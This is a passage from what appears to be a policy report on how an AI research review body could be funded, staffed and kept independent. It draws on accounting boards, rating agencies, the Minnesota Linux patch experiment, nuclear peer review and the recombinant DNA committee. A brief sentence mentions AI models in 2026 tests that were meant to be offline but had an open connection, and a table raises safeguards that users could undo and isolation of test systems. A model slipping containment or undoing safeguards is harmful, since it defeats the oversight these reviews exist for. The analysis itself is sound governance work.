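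Regulation may help without changing who pays. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, found that rating agencies paid by investors had tended to change ratings first, but that this lead weakened after American reforms between 2002 and 2006.

Issuer payment very probably raised some ratings before 2008. How much of the crisis it explains is less certain.

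### Which safeguards mattered?

Industry ultimately provides much of the money in each of these cases, but the funding models differ in what a payer can do after a decision it dislikes.

| Funding model | Who pays | What an unhappy payer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FASB's fee | Listed companies, by market value | Complain to Congress or the SEC |
| IASB's mix | Governments, licence holders, audit firms, companies | Give less next year; a government can also reject the standard |
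| Rating paid for by the issuer | The borrower whose bond the agency rates | Hire another agency |
| Rating paid for by investors | Subscribers who use the ratings | Cancel the subscription |

Independence is most at risk when the payer chooses the reviewer and pays for each review. An AI review body could probably take the industry's money safely if every lab owed a fee based on its size and no lab could pick its own reviewer. The second condition would be hard to meet under proposals to license competing private regulators for AI.

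The effect of the other safeguards is harder to judge. The accounting boards differ from rating agencies in their trustees, their rules on former employers and their public drafts, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes. In October 2008 the rules on appointments and former employers stayed in force but made no difference, because the pressure came from governments. The IASB lost one of the four kinds of independence, control of its agenda. The public draft was the safeguard that would have hindered the politicians, and they needed the trustees to remove it.

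One objection is that a board this protected will lose touch with practice. Its members left their jobs years ago, and they may write rules that are sound in theory but cost too much to apply. The danger would be greater for AI, since someone who left a lab two years ago has missed several generations of models.

The boards deal with this by recruiting from the industry and by giving people who still work in it a formal way to advise. These advisers can tell a board that a rule will not work, but they cannot vote it down. In November 2026, FASB's trustees appointed a Disney executive to the board (Umesh, 2026, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*). The same month, the IASB's forum of people who prepare company accounts gained four members (Umesh, 2026, *IASB's Global Preparers Forum adds four members*). FASB's advisory council spent part of its March 2026 meeting on data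 centers and the growth of private lending (Deloitte, 2026, *FASB Posts FASAC Meeting Recap*).

This approach seems to meet the need for knowledge well, but the need for speed less well. Francine McKenna, who teaches and writes about accounting, told CFO Dive that projects the Financial Accounting Standards Board does not treat as a priority can take 14 years, as its revenue standard did. An AI review body could not wait that long for its criteria, so it would need short comment periods and frequent revisions.

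Companies do not seem to want a standards board they can influence, because a company that can influence the board has to assume that its competitors can too. When politicians considered giving another body influence over the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), groups representing auditors, investors and businesses defended it in a letter published by the Center for Audit Quality (2016).

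## What expertise must reviewers have, and when does expertise become capture?

Reviewers with no ties to a field can still fail because they do not understand the work. A university board failed this way over the "hypocrite commits" experiment on Linux by Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota.

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can propose a change to it, called a patch, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Wu and Lu wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a new security flaw inside a small, useful-looking repair. They sent patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses without asking the maintainers to take part in a study.

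The fullest account is a statement by the program committee of the security conference that accepted the resulting paper (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three of the five patches contained bugs. The maintainers rejected all three, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs.

### What the reviewers missed

Wu and Lu went to their IRB only after the experiment, when people had objected to the paper's abstract on Twitter and the conference's chairs had asked them to clear things up. The board decided that the study was not human subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper. Wheeler (2021), writing on a security mailing list, criticized both the late application and the board's willingness to let through an experiment on people who had not consented.

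The board did not have enough information about the experiment. The program committee later read the IRB documents and concluded that they described it in too little detail.

The board probably also lacked knowledge of how people make software. The study looked like research on code, but a board member who knew the kernel would have realized that a person reads each patch, that the experiment worked by deceiving that person, and that an accepted bug could spread to computers around the world. That member could have asked who would receive the patches and how the researchers would stop a bad one. The committee noted that many ethical problems in security research, such as how to disclose a vulnerability, may be "completely unfamiliar to IRBs".

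Better-informed board members might still have reached the same ruling, since even the program committee could not agree on whether the study counted as human subjects research. But the committee had no doubt that the researchers had violated other people's autonomy. It also thought that a test on a simulated software project would have had at least as much scientific value and much less potential for harm.

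The security experts had done no better at first. Four of them reviewed the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed up. These reviewers had the technical knowledge that the IRB lacked, but they were mainly judging whether the research was new and interesting.

The full investigation began only after the maintainers reacted to another project by the same group in April 2021. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to recheck all its earlier ones (TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). The university had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018 (HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*). Early in the review, *A statement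 on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021) reported that the vast majority seemed to be in good faith, and no deliberately buggy code turned out to have reached the main kernel.

In an open letter, Linderud, Torres-Arias and other security practitioners asked the conference to reconsider the paper. The authors withdrew it before the committee could vote on a retraction. The team apologized for an "inappropriately designed" project in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

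The failure of review harmed people who had nothing to do with the study. Maintainers had to recheck hundreds of patches, and honest developers at the university lost the right to contribute. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, demanded, among other things, that the university's IRB normally ensure consent in future experiments on people (Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*).

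### How security conferences changed their ethics review

IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee for its 2022 conference, with members who had a background in human subjects research or related fields. IRB approval would no longer exempt a paper from ethics review. The same year, USENIX Security, another leading conference, set up its own committee of 15 experienced reviewers from different research areas.

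*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues for a November 2026 conference, traced these changes through 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 security researchers. In a typical case, an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. One or two committee members then read it, ask the authors questions through the submission system and try to settle the problem. The committee makes a recommendation, but the program chairs decide. IEEE S&P originally said its committee could reject papers itself.

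A committee that sees only flagged papers depends on technical reviewers to notice ethical problems, and in the Linux case they failed to. Authors may not notice them either. One interviewee said the worst papers are "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". USENIX therefore required an ethics section in every paper from 2025. In the first cycle it rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. A program chair said of the rule that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", and some junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

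A smaller change, pairing philosophers with technical reviewers to judge papers together, is the most promising for an AI review body. USENIX did this in 2025, when it added philosophers to its committee. The two interviewees who raised it thought it had worked well. That is weak evidence, but the other interviewees also liked the idea of adding outside ethics experts, rating it 4.6 out of 5 on average. However, Hantke and colleagues had told them to ignore practical constraints, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably favor ethics experts more than their peers do.

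These committees see a paper only after the experiment is over, so some junior researchers wanted to consult one earlier. Two senior interviewees said that authors could once do this, but that the service closed because few people used it.

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) draws experts from the nuclear field and sends them into American plants while work is under way. The utilities that owned the country's reactors founded this nonprofit in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. INPO sets standards for running a plant and checks whether its members meet them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separately licenses and inspects the same plants.

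INPO describes its current methods in its own chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026:

1. Between visits, INPO follows each plant's operating data. One staff member watches about six plants for early signs of decline.
2. About every two years, a team visits. Full peer reviews usually involve 18 to 25 people, and the visits between them use a smaller team, whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing.
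3. The team observes the plant's staff at work, including how operators handle simulated emergencies. It compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the legal requirements.
4. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person. The team often includes hunches about problems that haven't yet affected performance.
5. INPO checks that the plant has fixed what the team found. If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board of directors. INPO can finally suspend its membership.

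The visiting teams include people who do the same jobs at other plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. Utilities also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and these loaned employees make up about a third of its technical workforce. INPO keeps its knowledge current by sending people back to their employers, whereas the accounting boards require members to cut ties with their old employers to make the boards independent.

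INPO's members help to develop its standards, but "INPO decides", according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO's board consists of its chief executive and the heads of member utilities, whose dues pay for most of its $110 million budget.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential because it thinks plant workers would otherwise be less frank. There are two main exceptions. The industry's collective insurer receives the reports, and the results affect what a utility pays for insurance. If INPO finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the plant's managers to evaluate and report the problem themselves, and makes sure the NRC hears about it if they don't.

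INPO has sometimes used its influence against its members' immediate financial interests. During its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

### Did the inspections make plants safer?

The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the policy scholar Joseph Rees. The title refers to the fear that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, which gave each utility a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Rees argued that INPO turned this fear into peer pressure among chief executives, and that this worked partly because everyone knew the NRC could step in.

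Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how INPO and the NRC depended on each other. INPO's experts had privately criticized the plant's management for years, but the utility did little until the NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing letter, and the top executives soon left.

In a later study, from 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on American reactors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Plants have continued to run reliably, and INPO says the median plant's capability factor, roughly the share of its full output it can produce, is now above 93%.

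These results are encouraging, but they cannot isolate INPO's contribution. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to it, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. INPO's head of industry strategy also told Camacho that recovering from even a simple unexpected shutdown costs about $10 million, so plants would have tried to avoid shutdowns anyway. And a plant that runs smoothly may still be at risk of a rare disaster.

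The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to an accident. In March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of its reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked fittings and eaten into the metal. NRC inspectors concluded that the plant had failed for years to detect the leak. Nobody was hurt, but GAO described it as the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

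An NRC task force blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC itself for not adequately reviewing experience at other plants. Spreading such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. On its usual schedule, INPO would also have sent a team to Davis-Besse while the corrosion was growing. In INPO's defense, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports only two earlier cases of this kind of damage, both in 1987, though it also describes the near miss as preventable.

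INPO's confidential report, which leaked to the *New York Times*, attributed the damage to the plant's putting production ahead of safety. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reported that INPO also warned the problem might be wider. In 2003 INPO began special review visits focused on leaks and corrosion in this kind of reactor. That response suggests that experienced generalists had not been enough, and that reviews also needed someone who already knew how boric acid corrodes steel.

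### The case for thinking experts will be captured

A review panel of leading machine learning researchers can be captured without anyone bribing them. Its members trained in the same departments as the applicants and publish at the same conferences. Some will later want a job at the lab whose project they are judging, or will need a colleague's approval for a project of their own. They have spent their careers in a field that rewards new abilities and quick publication, and they were chosen for the panel because they are good at it. When an exciting result comes with an uncertain risk, they will naturally find the result easier to appreciate than the risk.

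Researchers would like this panel because it would be quick and polite, understand their work, and approve most of what they proposed. Having little to fear, they would submit projects willingly and describe them frankly. On this view, researchers' trust is not evidence that a review body is good, and unusual popularity should arouse suspicion. The IRB surveys cannot answer this objection because they record whether researchers liked a board, without assessing whether its decisions were right.

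The Linux case supports the objection. Nothing suggests that the four reviewers stood to gain from the paper, but all four recommended accepting it. They shared their field's sense of what made a good paper, and this was enough for them to overlook an experiment that the whole committee later found unethical. INPO's warning after Davis-Besse also supports the objection. If a whole industry has drifted towards putting production first, an inspector on loan from another plant may see nothing unusual.

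People also move between reviewing and being reviewed. Ho Nieh worked at the NRC for more than 19 years, then became a vice president at a nuclear utility, which lent him to INPO (Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). He now chairs the NRC. He told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has defended a plan for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Few people know both organizations so well, so he may well be right. But his career also gives outsiders reason to wonder whether loyalty has influenced his judgment, and they have no easy way to check.

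Still, shared interests don't always make reviewers lenient. INPO's members wanted it to be hard on weak plants because they expected to suffer for a neighbor's accident. It is doubtful that AI labs would feel the same. A disaster at one lab could bring strict regulation for all of them, but a lab might also welcome a delay to a rival's model. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* gave several reasons why INPO's methods would be harder to use in offshore drilling, and at least three of them also apply to AI: the industry is more fragmented, cooperation between executives raises antitrust concerns, and companies would worry about exposing proprietary information.

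New reactor companies may be a better guide than the old utilities to how AI labs would behave. Of nine companies in a federal program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026, though another hoped to. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen INPO's benefits and are more likely to regard it as red tape. An adviser to one newcomer said it was too early to commit without knowing what the NRC would require.

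### Can anything keep experts honest?

One common remedy is a mixed panel, like an IRB, that seats people from outside the field beside specialists. The pairing of philosophers with security researchers at USENIX is a hopeful sign that outsiders can contribute without slowing everyone down. But the Minnesota board shows that a mixed panel can still lack the one kind of knowledge it needs. Outsiders also need power. INPO's advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry can only give advice. Whether to include members of the public is a separate question, because they would be there to represent people, not to supply expertise.

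A second safeguard is an outside regulator that can act when the experts will not. It has the strongest evidence, since the NRC's shutdown of Peach Bottom did what years of private criticism had not. After the 2010 disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill similarly concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that the offshore drilling industry would not adequately reduce its risks without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone could not reduce them as far as possible. Its co-chairman said that any drilling equivalent of INPO should supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)).

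Regulators can be captured too. Before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, the NRC had let the plant delay shutting down for a crack inspection. Ideastream Public Media's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reports that the NRC's inspector general and the GAO both investigated whether industry pressure had influenced that decision. The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's losses, but the NRC's chairman disputed this.

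Another danger is that each body will rely on the other. The National Academies have described how the NRC lets INPO take the lead in accrediting training programs and reviews INPO's work. This avoids duplication, but if the NRC also cuts inspections because it trusts the industry's culture, INPO's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. A regulator backing an AI panel would need to inspect some projects itself, including some that the panel had approved.

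Rotation means replacing reviewers regularly so that they don't settle into comfortable relationships. INPO's staff loans show that rotation keeps knowledge fresh, but not that it makes reviewers more independent, because the borrowed staff go back to the companies INPO inspects. Rotation has also caused problems at security conferences, where chairs change often and like to try new rules. Half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that the ethics guidelines changed from year to year. Staggered terms, with a few members leaving at a time, should reduce that problem. A rule against taking a job with an applicant for a year or two after leaving the panel would do more to prevent capture, though it would make recruiting harder.

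Disclosing conflicts of interest and doing nothing more is the weakest of the usual remedies. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate how much money was in jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose the incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating coins is very different from reviewing research, but the result is a good reason to prefer that members with a conflict step aside. After the H5N1 dispute, that rule should clearly also cover outside experts who advise a panel.

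In a small field, a strict conflict-of-interest rule might exclude everyone who understands the newest systems. A panel could instead hear from an expert with a conflict on questions of fact, then ask that person to leave before it discusses the decision.

### The experts an AI panel would need

An AI panel would need at least four kinds of expertise, and the cases so far suggest what could happen without each.

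| Expertise | A question it would answer | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning | Could someone cheaply restore an ability that the developers removed from the model? | The panel accepts a safeguard that a competent user can undo in an afternoon |
| The domain of harm | Would these instructions work in a real laboratory, and are they already in textbooks? | The panel blocks harmless work, or misses the one detail an attacker lacked |
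| Security | Is the test system really cut off from the internet, and who could steal the model? | The panel approves an experiment that only looks contained |
| Research ethics | Who would bear a risk without having agreed to it? | The panel treats an experiment on people as a study of code |

The expertise a panel needs depends on the harm a project could cause. A model that designs proteins calls for a biologist, and one that finds flaws in power grid software calls for someone who has run a grid. A panel could keep permanent members for machine learning, security and research ethics, and call in other specialists from a list. Those specialists need to know the particular hazard, because a general biologist may know little about a given virus, just as a good manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant knew little about corrosion.

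The risk of capture varies with a reviewer's field. People who understand the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, have done so in the past, or would like to. A virologist or a grid engineer usually has less to gain from an AI lab's approval. It would therefore make sense for the panel to rely on machine learning experts to say what a model can do, but not to give them a majority when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Researchers may object to being judged by people who couldn't have done the work. Pairing each outsider with a specialist, as USENIX did, should spare researchers the most naive questions.

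Experts with the right knowledge still need to see more than an application form. The Minnesota board ruled on a description that left out important details, while INPO's teams watch operators at work. A security expert who read only the plan for Anthropic's 2026 tests would have had little reason to doubt that the models were offline, but one who could inspect the test system might have found the open connection.

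## Who should have a seat besides the researchers?

Deciding how much risk to accept takes more than technical judgment, so two organizations have shared such decisions with people outside the field. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) added individual members of the public to a panel of scientists. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private standard setter for timber, gives votes to organized interests such as businesses, unions and conservation groups.

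### Scientists start by regulating themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms. They often grew this recombinant DNA in a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. It also asked NIH for an advisory committee, and NIH created the RAC that October. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known case of a scientist breaking the voluntary pause.

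Berg then organized an international meeting at Asilomar, a conference center in California, in February 1975. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), he drew up the guest list of about 150 scientists, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had more of a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. On the last morning, they agreed, with only four or five people voting against, that most work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk.

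The organizers of the Asilomar conference invited one member of Science for the People, who could not come. They turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organizations (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Critics have since faulted the meeting for leaving out people whom the technology might affect. The scientists also had interests of their own. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before the meeting, and Berg, one of the organizers, knew about the plans (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

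The RAC, whose first members were mostly scientists, met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules. It first got into serious trouble with researchers for being too lenient. In mid-1975 it approved a draft of permanent guidelines at a meeting that some of its more cautious members missed, and many scientists thought the draft weakened what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg objected, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. A new subcommittee with more cautious members rewrote the draft, and the RAC tightened it in December.

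This episode suggests that researchers can trust reviewers who sometimes say no. But the protesters also had self-interested motives. Leading scientists in the field thought that they would lose the public's confidence if the guidelines were weak, and that Congress might then write much harsher rules.

### The public gets involved

Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in July 1975, decided the public had to have a say before the guidelines took effect. NIH therefore revived a dormant advisory committee to the director and gave it 20 members, only four of them scientists familiar with molecular biology. The others included a federal judge, two ethicists, two college students and a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs. The RAC wrote the technical rules, and this broader group discussed them in public. NIH published summaries of the meetings and answered each comment it received.

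According to Peterson, NIH's deputy director for science warned Fredrickson that researchers were "close to mutiny waiting for the Guidelines". NIH issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976, 16 months after Asilomar. Public consultation can account for only about the last six of those months, since the RAC had spent the first ten arguing over its own draft.

The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and protective clothing. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory. At a second hearing two weeks later, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months,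 according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

The council also asked for a citizens' review board. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research and a few neutral citizens. In an August letter to the council, the city manager rejected this plan because he expected it to set the members against one another (City of Cambridge, 1976). The city chose residents with no stake in the dispute. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development, and none had done research in biology. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury, hearing each side in turn.

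The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that in February 1977 the council adopted nearly all of the board's proposals and voted down the mayor's attempt to ban the work completely.

Biologists had feared that untrained people would panic, but the lay jury did not. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost about seven months on their riskier experiments, then received permission to proceed after close examination by their neighbors. The case is less reassuring about whether a lay jury can resist a well-prepared side. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists in favor of the research had the more polished argument, although the available data also supported them.

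### Public members join the RAC

In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of NIH's parent department, expanded the RAC to 25 members, a third of them non-scientists. The RAC also took over the work of the broader advisory committee. Its new chairman, Ray Thornton, was a former congressman. Berg and several other scientists protested that lay people would not understand the science. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson shared this worry but later supported the change because the new members under Thornton helped to calm the politics.

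The rules were already loosening by then. Tests and workshops in 1977 and 1978 had found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. According to the National Library of Medicine, Roy Curtiss, an early RAC member who had stopped some of his own experiments in 1974, now thought work with the strain was harmless and asked for easier rules. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. That September the enlarged committee voted to let most experiments with the strain proceed at the lowest level of containment, and some members who had voted against the change wrote to Fredrickson to object.

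Nobody seems to have surveyed scientists before and after the public members joined, so the evidence on whether those members raised or lowered scientists' trust is indirect.

Some of the evidence suggests that trust fell. In 1980 and 1981 several of Asilomar's organizers proposed abolishing the RAC and turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, though probably mainly because they now thought the danger was small. Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was calling the RAC "ponderous" by the start of 1979, when the new members had barely begun.

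Other evidence suggests that trust held steady or rose. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the RAC their plans for large-scale production. When a later NIH director tried to abolish the committee in 1996, the American Society for Microbiology was among the groups that opposed the move. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, describes both episodes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The companies may not have cooperated out of trust alone, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the NIH guidelines.

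Violations do not settle the question either. Cook-Deegan counts two known breaches of the guidelines in federally funded research, one before the public members joined and one after, which is too few to show a trend. In early 1977 two researchers in San Francisco used a gene carrier that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. One of them had cloned the rat insulin gene, and he destroyed the bacteria after his lab chief spoke to an NIH official. When the laboratory announced in May that it had cloned the gene, its directors did not mention the breach, and a reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. In 1980 a Los Angeles physician put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. The San Francisco case does show that researchers could be less than candid with a committee made up mostly of their colleagues.

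The only survey figures come from the local committees that applied the guidelines at universities and companies. Each committee had to include outside members. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) reports answers from 261 committee chairs. Three-quarters would have kept the outside members even if the rules had not required them, and about 70% agreed that these members helped the committee review colleagues' proposals impartially. Only a minority thought the committee spent too much time explaining technical matters to outside members.

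These results are less encouraging than they would be if the outsiders had been lay people. GAO also found that the most common background among the outsiders was genetic engineering, so the chairs were mostly praising scientists from other institutions. The chairs were also reviewers themselves, and the applicants might have answered differently.

The fears of 1978 appear to have been exaggerated. The public members probably did little to lower scientists' trust in the RAC, and they gave scientists a reason to value it by calming Congress. At least 12 bills to regulate the research came before Congress between 1976 and 1979, and none became law. That must also be partly due to the growing evidence that the research was safe.

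### From the laboratory to the patient

In the mid-1980s, with little left to do about laboratory safety, the RAC turned to gene therapy, the use of recombinant DNA to treat patients. The first application to put a foreign gene into people shows how public review by a diverse committee could delay an experiment. The RAC approved the experiment on a split vote in 1988, but the NIH director wanted unanimity. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the applicants, recalls that this seemed a strange demand on a contentious issue. The team supplied more data and won a second vote in December by 13 to 0, with one abstention. A month later the activist Jeremy Rifkin announced a lawsuit over the review process, and the first patient had to wait until May 1989.

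The director caused the first delay by giving each member something close to a veto, and Rifkin, a critic who had no seat, caused the second. No lay member caused either delay. Inviting Rifkin to join might have prevented the lawsuit, or it might have made unanimity impossible.

The RAC survived a 1996 attempt to abolish it, but with 15 members instead of 25. BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise* credits pressure from Congress and bioethics advocates. They argued, among other things, that the RAC reviewed experiments in public while the FDA did so in private. As gene therapy became routine, NIH sent fewer cases to the committee. From 2016, local boards decided which proposals were new enough to need RAC review, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In 2019, NIH ended the RAC's review of individual experiments and replaced the RAC with a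 committee that advises on emerging technologies in general.

### Giving votes to organized interests

Some critics of recombinant DNA research wanted the public to have more than a few seats filled by hand-picked citizens. Science for the People's "Dealing With Experts" argued that scientists' careers depend on exploiting discoveries quickly, so they see the risks and benefits differently from most working people. It suggested that the public could exercise control through organizations such as labor unions.

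The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) works on a similar principle. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organizations founded it in 1993, a year after governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. The FSC writes standards for managing forests, and auditors check individual forests against them. Companies can put the FSC label on wood and paper from forests that pass.

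Each member joins one of three chambers. The economic chamber is for businesses such as timber companies and retailers, the social chamber for groups such as unions and indigenous organizations, and the environmental chamber for conservation groups. Each chamber has a third of the votes, regardless of how many members it has. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from the richer countries of the global North and members from the South. If a chamber had 300 northern members and 100 southern ones, each southern vote would count three times as much as a northern one.

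A motion passes at the FSC's general assembly only if it wins a majority in every chamber, so two chambers cannot impose a rule on the third. The founders gave economic interests only a quarter of the votes, but in 1996 the FSC changed the split to a third for each chamber.

Major retailers adopted the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) label, often after environmental campaigns against them, and the FSC now certifies well over 100 million hectares of forest. Most of this is in the temperate and northern forests of richer countries, although alarm about tropical forests was a major reason for creating the scheme. Southern members have half of the votes, but voting power doesn't fund audits or create customers who will pay more for certified wood.

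Landowners and companies that thought the FSC too strict, or too close to campaigners, set up alternatives. The American timber industry's trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s. European forest owners followed in 1999 with what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which covers more land than the FSC does. The American scheme later split from the trade association and divided its board equally among economic, social and environmental members, evidently because its backers thought a label controlled by industry was hard to believe.

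The FSC has also lost environmental groups. Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland withdrew its support in 2008, the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation left in 2010, and Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018. They complained mainly that the FSC was certifying badly managed forests. The environmental chamber could block weak standards but could not make auditors enforce the standards it had approved. Forest companies choose and pay their auditors, just as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies, and giving campaigners a third of the votes did not change that.

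An AI review body could also lose support from both industry and civil society. A company that disliked its rules might sponsor a friendlier body, and a civil society group that thought its rulings too lax might publicly resign.

### Citizens or delegates?

A lay member like those in Cambridge can change their mind after hearing the evidence without having to explain it to anyone. This makes agreement easier, and researchers may find someone with no cause to promote less threatening. But nobody outside the review body has to accept a lay member's decisions. Lay members' authority depends on whoever appointed them, and a few citizens can easily defer to the specialists around them.

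Lay members do not always defer. One participant complained at the time that the RAC had voted on a proposal to work with genes from the foot-and-mouth virus before learning of an outbreak next to the laboratory that handled the virus. Sheldon Krimsky, one of the public members, told the committee about the outbreak. He was not a typical citizen, since he was the urban policy scholar from the Cambridge board and had by then studied the subject for several years. Lay members seem to become more useful with long terms and time to read, though they also become less like the public they were chosen to represent.

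Delegates from organizations know what their side needs and can defend a compromise to their supporters. An environmental group that has voted for a rule will find it hard to campaign against that rule later. But delegates have less freedom to change their minds, and if they quit, they damage the body more than an unknown citizen would. Filling seats this way also leaves out people whom no organization represents.

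The two models differ most in what they offer researchers. IRBs and the RAC gave the public a few seats on panels where scientists remained the majority. Under the FSC's model, researchers would be one bloc among several but would have a guaranteed veto over the rules. The researchers surveyed in Singapore ranked extra lay members last and a chance to state their own case much higher. They might well accept more outsiders in exchange for a veto, which few review bodies have ever given researchers.

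### Does representation cost speed and scientific credibility?

Broader membership made the RAC more legitimate without making it slower or less scientifically sound, although a common view holds that letting more people in does both. The RAC was slowest from 1976 to 1978, when scientists still dominated it, and it relaxed its rules fastest after the public members arrived. Walters blames the earlier delay mainly on the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposed change looked like a violation. He thinks an activist secretary and an anxious Congress may also have slowed the process. He estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set the research back by two or three years at most.

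The RAC's experience shows that a committee of experts can be slow when outsiders distrust it. But we can't tell whether the public members made the RAC faster, because the evidence of safety was arriving at the same time.

The FSC is a better example of the delay involved. It used to refuse to certify most plantations that had replaced natural forest after November 1994. In 2017 its members asked for a new approach, but they took until 2022 to agree to move the cutoff to the end of 2020 for companies that repaired the earlier damage.

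The change of date also bears on scientific credibility. Ecological research could not have determined either date, because each was a negotiated answer to the question of how long to hold past clearing against a company. A vote is a proper way to settle that question, but not whether a bacterium can survive in the gut, and nothing in the record suggests that the RAC's public members tried to put such factual questions to a vote. Representation probably harms scientific credibility only when delegates start to bargain over facts.

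### Seats for AI

AI research affects at least five groups with different interests, including developers of open-weight models, who publish a trained model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

| Group | What it would probably want | Where it would meet resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company researchers | Confidential review, and the same rules for every rival | Academics and the public, who could not check the rulings |
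| Academic and independent researchers | Cheap review, access to models, freedom to publish | Companies whose flaws they would expose |
| Open-weight developers | Permission to release models without controlling who uses them | People exposed to misuse, because nobody can recall a released model |
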